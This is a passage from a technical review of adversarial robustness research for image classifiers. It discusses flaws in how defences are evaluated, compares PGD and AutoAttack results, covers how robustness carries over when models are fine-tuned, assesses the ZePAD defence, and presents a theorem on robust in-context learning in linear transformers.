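They warned that the list might not cover every case, but researchers began to treat it as a test that a defence could pass. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, found a counterexample. They studied a defence that adds random noise to a network's weights during adversarial training and at test time, and that had passed all five checks. These are their results at 4/255 for a ResNet-50 trained from scratch on 100 ImageNet classes and a small vision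 transformer fine-tuned from pre-trained weights on all 1,000:

| Network | No noise, PGD-10 | Noise, PGD-10 | Noise, PGD-10 with averaged gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 50.9% | 60.6% | 44.5% |
| DeiT-S | 27.2% | 31.1% | 25.9% |

The noise appeared to add 9.7 points of robustness to the ResNet-50, but when the attack averaged 25 gradients per step, the noisy network was 6.4 points less robust than the plain one. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding this averaged attack to the checks, though they accept that it won't catch every case either. A network that passes the checks may still be vulnerable to another attack.

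### PGD and AutoAttack on the same fine-tuned models

Xu and colleagues tested each of their fine-tuned networks with both PGD-10 and AutoAttack at 8/255. These are the results for an adversarially pre-trained ResNet-50:

| Dataset | TRADES-like loss, PGD-10 | TRADES-like loss, AutoAttack | AutoLoRa, PGD-10 | AutoLoRa, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 56.5% | 51.7% | 57.2% | 52.0% |
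| CIFAR-100 | 33.3% | 28.3% | 35.3% | 29.5% |
| DTD (textures) | 27.4% | 23.4% | 30.2% | 25.6% |
| Stanford Dogs | 24.9% | 12.7% | 25.3% | 17.4% |
| CUB (birds) | 28.4% | 23.1% | 31.1% | 24.4% |
| Caltech256 | 47.8% | 42.2% | 47.8% | 42.6% |

AutoAttack lowered the robust accuracy of networks trained with the TRADES-like loss by 4 to 6 points on five datasets and halved it on Stanford Dogs. Part of the drop may come from choosing each network's checkpoint by its accuracy under PGD-10, which favours weights that happen to resist that attack.

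The weaker attack, PGD-10, also distorts comparisons between methods. On Stanford Dogs, AutoLoRa's lead was 0.5 points under PGD-10 and 4.7 under AutoAttack. With a ResNet-18 on DTD, its lead shrank from 3.9 points to 1.5. A difference of one or two points under PGD-10 is therefore weak evidence that one fine-tuning method is more robust than another. For CLIP, accuracy can drop far more under a stronger attack, as when the TGA-ZSR encoder fell from 37.9% to 0.07%.

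AutoAttack also helps to show how much Hendrycks and colleagues gained from adversarial pre-training. In Croce and Hein's results for CIFAR-10, the pre-trained network has 54.9% robust accuracy, compared with 44.0% for Mądry and colleagues' network and 53.4% for the one that Rice and colleagues trained from scratch. Most of the original gain disappears against the stronger baseline, as might be expected from the history of robust overfitting.

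### Attacks in other norms and common corruptions

Adversarial training in one norm gives only limited protection against attacks in others, as Athalye and colleagues noted. In *A Guide to Robust Generalization*, Heuillet and colleagues (2025) measured how well robustness carries over in fine-tuning. They fine-tuned 40 pre-trained models, with 5 to 90 million weights each, using both plain adversarial training and TRADES. For each method, they compared three training plans: 50 epochs on all weights, 5 epochs on all weights, and 50 epochs of linear probing. They used six small datasets, for a total of 1,440 training configurations.

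All the training attacks used an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 4/255. The tests used clean images, attacks in three norms, and common corruptions such as noise, blur, snow and JPEG compression. The $\ell_2$ radius was 2, which lets an attacker move four pixel values across their whole range, and the $\ell_1$ radius was 75, enough to do the same to 75 values. The new difficulty comes from these large changes to a few values, because perturbations of the same size spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image would change each value by only 1.3 and 0.13 levels out of 255, well within the training radius of 4 levels.

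Each model's overall score is the sum of its accuracies on the five tests across the six datasets, so a perfect model would score 30. The highest score was 19.79, an average accuracy of 66%. ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network with ordinary supervised pre-training on ImageNet-22k, achieved it after 50 epochs of TRADES on all weights. Clean images and common corruptions can contribute at most 12 points, so this model must have averaged at least 43% under the three kinds of attack.

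Convolutional networks performed best on all six datasets. The best hybrid of convolution and attention averaged 63%, and the best pure transformer averaged 60%. On Caltech101 and a set of satellite images, the best models exceeded 80% in all five tests.

Models that did well in one test also tended to do well in the others, with an average rank correlation of about 0.8. This supports choosing a model by its $\ell_\infty$ results when no other tests are available. But rank correlation measures only how similarly the tests order the models, so every model could still lose a lot of accuracy when the norm changes.

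The reported accuracies under attack are probably somewhat too high. Heuillet and colleagues describe alternating AutoAttack's four attacks across the test images, whereas the standard test counts an image as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under all four.

TRADES scored higher than plain adversarial training for 34 of the 40 models when fine-tuning updated all weights for 50 epochs. Its loss includes clean images from the first epoch, which may help an ordinary model avoid the slow start that Ngnawé and colleagues described. It may also raise the score mainly through clean accuracy, because the score combines all five tests. Heuillet and colleagues report a further benefit from switching losses after adversarial pre-training. But all of their adversarially pre-trained models had used plain adversarial training, so switching meant choosing TRADES.

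### Adversarial pre-training when compute is short

Heuillet and colleagues conclude that adversarial pre-training is clearly the best choice when fine-tuning must use little compute. They base this on a second ranking, which gives a model points for every other model it outperforms in each test. Adversarially pre-trained models took the top four places after 5 epochs of fine-tuning and the top eight in linear probing, but ranked no higher than ninth after 50 epochs of fine-tuning all weights.

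That ranking is misleading when most models do badly. In linear probing, EfficientNet-B0 with TRADES came tenth out of 80 with a total score of 0.54, slightly below the 0.55 that random guessing would score. A network that always gives the same answer keeps its chance-level accuracy under any attack, so it ranks above every network whose accuracy falls to zero.

Average accuracy gives a less clear result. The table compares models with ordinary and adversarial pre-training on the same dataset, the 1,000-class ImageNet, using whichever loss scored higher:

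| Model | All weights, 50 epochs: ordinary / adversarial | All weights, 5 epochs: ordinary / adversarial | Linear probing: ordinary / adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 29.6% / 39.3% | 10.9% / 22.0% | 11.6% / 20.6% |
| DeiT-S | 28.0% / 44.0% | 18.0% / 12.7% | 9.9% / 30.4% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 52.0% / 49.0% | 18.4% / 25.8% | 14.6% / 25.2% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 54.7% / 55.4% | 21.4% / 11.2% | 18.7% / 11.3% |
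| ViT-B | 41.7% / 30.9% | 13.9% / 9.5% | 14.5% / 5.8% |

In linear probing, adversarial pre-training helped the three medium-sized models a lot and hurt the two large ones. The results for the large models are hard to believe, because Hua and colleagues' robust vision transformer reached 79.4% clean and 48.2% robust accuracy on Caltech256 with only a new head, while the robust ViT-B here averaged 5.8%. Poor tuning is a likely cause, since the search for a learning rate and other settings was limited to 140 minutes for every model, which allowed fewer trials for the large ones.

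The average can also make fragile models look better than they are. An encoder with 75% accuracy on clean images, 60% on corrupted ones and 0% under all three attacks would average 27%, close to the best result in linear probing. The benchmark therefore doesn't overturn the earlier evidence that a frozen encoder has to be robust already. It supports using an ordinary convolutional model when there is enough compute to train all the weights. For ConvNeXt-B, pre-training on the larger ImageNet-22k added 11 points of average accuracy, while adversarial pre-training on the smaller ImageNet added less than one.

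### Ordinary fine-tuning by the next user

Publishing a robust encoder helps only if it stays robust after other people adapt it. Xu and colleagues, for example, downloaded their robust ResNets from the models released publicly with Salman and colleagues' *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020). A user who doesn't think about attacks would fine-tune such a model on clean images.

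If a user updates all the weights of a robust model, robust accuracy can fall to almost zero, as Chen and colleagues and Hua and colleagues found. Shafahi and colleagues showed in 2019 that robustness survives if the user updates only the last few blocks. Robust CLIP encoders kept much of their robustness inside LLaVA because nobody trained them further.

In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a vision transformer on clean images in seven ways and attacked it every 50 steps early in training, using 15-step PGD at only 1/255. On Caltech256, clean accuracy reached about 90% within 1,000 steps for several methods. Robust accuracy rose to about 25% around step 400 and then fell to about 10%.

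The early rise doesn't mean the encoder became more robust. A model with a new, random head gets almost every image wrong, and robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, so both have to rise as the head learns the classes. Later, clean accuracy stayed high while the share of correct answers that survived the attack dropped to about one in nine, which suggests the model had come to rely on fragile features. Stopping early would have kept more robustness, but 25% at such a small radius is still poor protection.

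To compare the methods, Li and colleagues took the best combinations of clean and robust accuracy from each run and measured the area under the resulting curve. Larger is better:

| Weights updated | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Caltech256 | CUB | Stanford Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias only | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Compacter (a smaller kind of adapter) | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
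| LoRA | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| All | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Head only | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

They recommend bias-only tuning for simple tasks and Compacter for complex ones, but the evidence for Compacter is weak because bias-only tuning was never more than 0.01 behind the best method. The experiment tested clean fine-tuning only on a fragile encoder with ordinary pre-training, so it doesn't show whether bias-only tuning would also preserve the robustness of an adversarially pre-trained one.

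When a model was fine-tuned on one style of image, such as clip art, and tested on others, its accuracy rose and then stayed roughly level, unlike its adversarial robustness. A user who checks a fine-tuned model only on unusual images could therefore miss a loss of adversarial robustness.

### A separate encoder for clean images

Lei and colleagues try to avoid the conflict by keeping clean and adversarial training in separate encoders. Their February 2026 defence, ZePAD, adversarially fine-tunes two public encoders with different kinds of pre-training and trains a third encoder on the user's clean images. Each encoder has its own head, and the final decision depends on how confident each one is. The third encoder should be most confident on clean images and the other two on perturbed ones.

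They call the defence "zero-sacrifice" because it aims to add robustness without lowering clean accuracy. An earlier method, Gen-AF, had raised robust accuracy from 35.6% to 62.3% but lowered clean accuracy from 82.0% to 68.7%. These are ZePAD's clean results, averaged over public encoders from 11 pre-training methods, all pre-trained on CIFAR-10:

| New task | Baseline | ZePAD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.3% | 93.6% |
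| STL-10 | 82.6% | 82.5% |
| Animals-10 | 88.5% | 98.1% |
| ImageNet20 | 63.1% | 73.4% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 79.2% | 94.5% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 66.4% | 94.6% |

Average clean accuracy hardly fell anywhere, although one encoder lost 3.8 points on CIFAR-10. The large gains on traffic signs and house numbers probably have little to do with the defence, because those images look nothing like CIFAR-10 and ZePAD includes an encoder trained on them. ZePAD also has to run three encoders for every image.

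Lei and colleagues report gains in robust accuracy of more than 73 points in some cases, but against an attacker who builds perturbations on the public encoder and has no access to the fine-tuned system. An attacker with full access could target the third encoder, which has had no adversarial training. Making that encoder highly confident in a wrong answer might override the other two. The same attack would threaten ZePAD's detection of adversarial examples, which relies on the same confidence scores. A convincing test would attack all three encoders and the decision rule together.

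### Learning a new task without changing the weights

A model that learns new tasks with its weights fixed can't lose robustness through fine-tuning. Transformers can learn this way through in-context learning, in which the input contains a few labelled examples followed by the case to classify. In October 2026, Soichiro Kumano proved in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* that, for one family of simple tasks, adversarially trained linear transformers can classify robustly from clean examples alone.

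In each task the label $y$ is +1 or −1 and the input is

$$x = y\,U a,\qquad a\sim\mathcal N(\mu,\Sigma).$$

The mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ are the same in every task. Only $U$ changes, which rotates or reflects the features at random. The model receives $N$ clean labelled examples and then a new input that an attacker has perturbed within an $\ell_2$ ball. Before the rotation, the classifier with the lowest possible error under attack has weights

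$$w=(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\mu,$$

where $\tau$ is zero without an attack and grows with the radius.

Suppose a classifier uses two independent features, one with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the other with a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Without an attack, the best weights are $1/1=1$ and $0.3/0.01=30$, so the classifier depends mostly on the second feature, which is weaker but more consistent. At a radius of about 0.58, $\tau$ is 1 and the best weights are $1/2=0.5$ and $0.3/1.01\approx0.3$.

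| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Best without an attack, weights (1, 30) | 99.9% | 0.9% |
| Best under attack, weights (0.5, 0.3) | 88.0% | 69.2% |

A model with ordinary pre-training learns to work out the first kind of weights from its examples, and one with adversarial pre-training learns to work out the second kind. Kumano proved that after adversarial pre-training on $T$ tasks, the error under attack exceeds the lowest possible error by at most about

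$$\frac{1}{\sqrt T}+\frac1N,$$

up to a constant factor. Both numbers have to grow for this excess to disappear. Ordinary pre-training can reach the lowest possible error under attack only when all the features that carry information have the same variance, because the two sets of weights then point in the same direction.

The theorem applies to a very narrow setting, in which every new task is a rotated or reflected copy of the same problem and the transformer uses a simplified, linear form of attention. It assumes at least as many layers as there are different variances among the informative features, which is two in the example. Fewer may be enough, since a two-layer model came close to the lowest possible error in an experiment where the theorem assumes ten. The main theorem also assumes that training finds the best possible weights. Kumano's proof that gradient-based training does so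 covers only a two-layer model with most of its weights fixed. The attacker may change the input to classify but not the labelled examples. Since the weights do not change after training, the theorem does not cover a robust encoder that is later fine-tuned.

Kumano also tested six-layer transformers with standard attention on pairs of image classes absent from pre-training. On Caltech256, adversarial pre-training raised accuracy under attack from 23.8% to 62.4% and lowered clean accuracy from 78.0% to 74.6%. On TinyImageNet, accuracy under attack rose from 27.6% to 52.8%, while clean accuracy fell from 77.4% to 67.0%. Guessing between two classes gives 50% accuracy, so the robustness on Caltech256 is modest and the TinyImageNet result is barely better than guessing.
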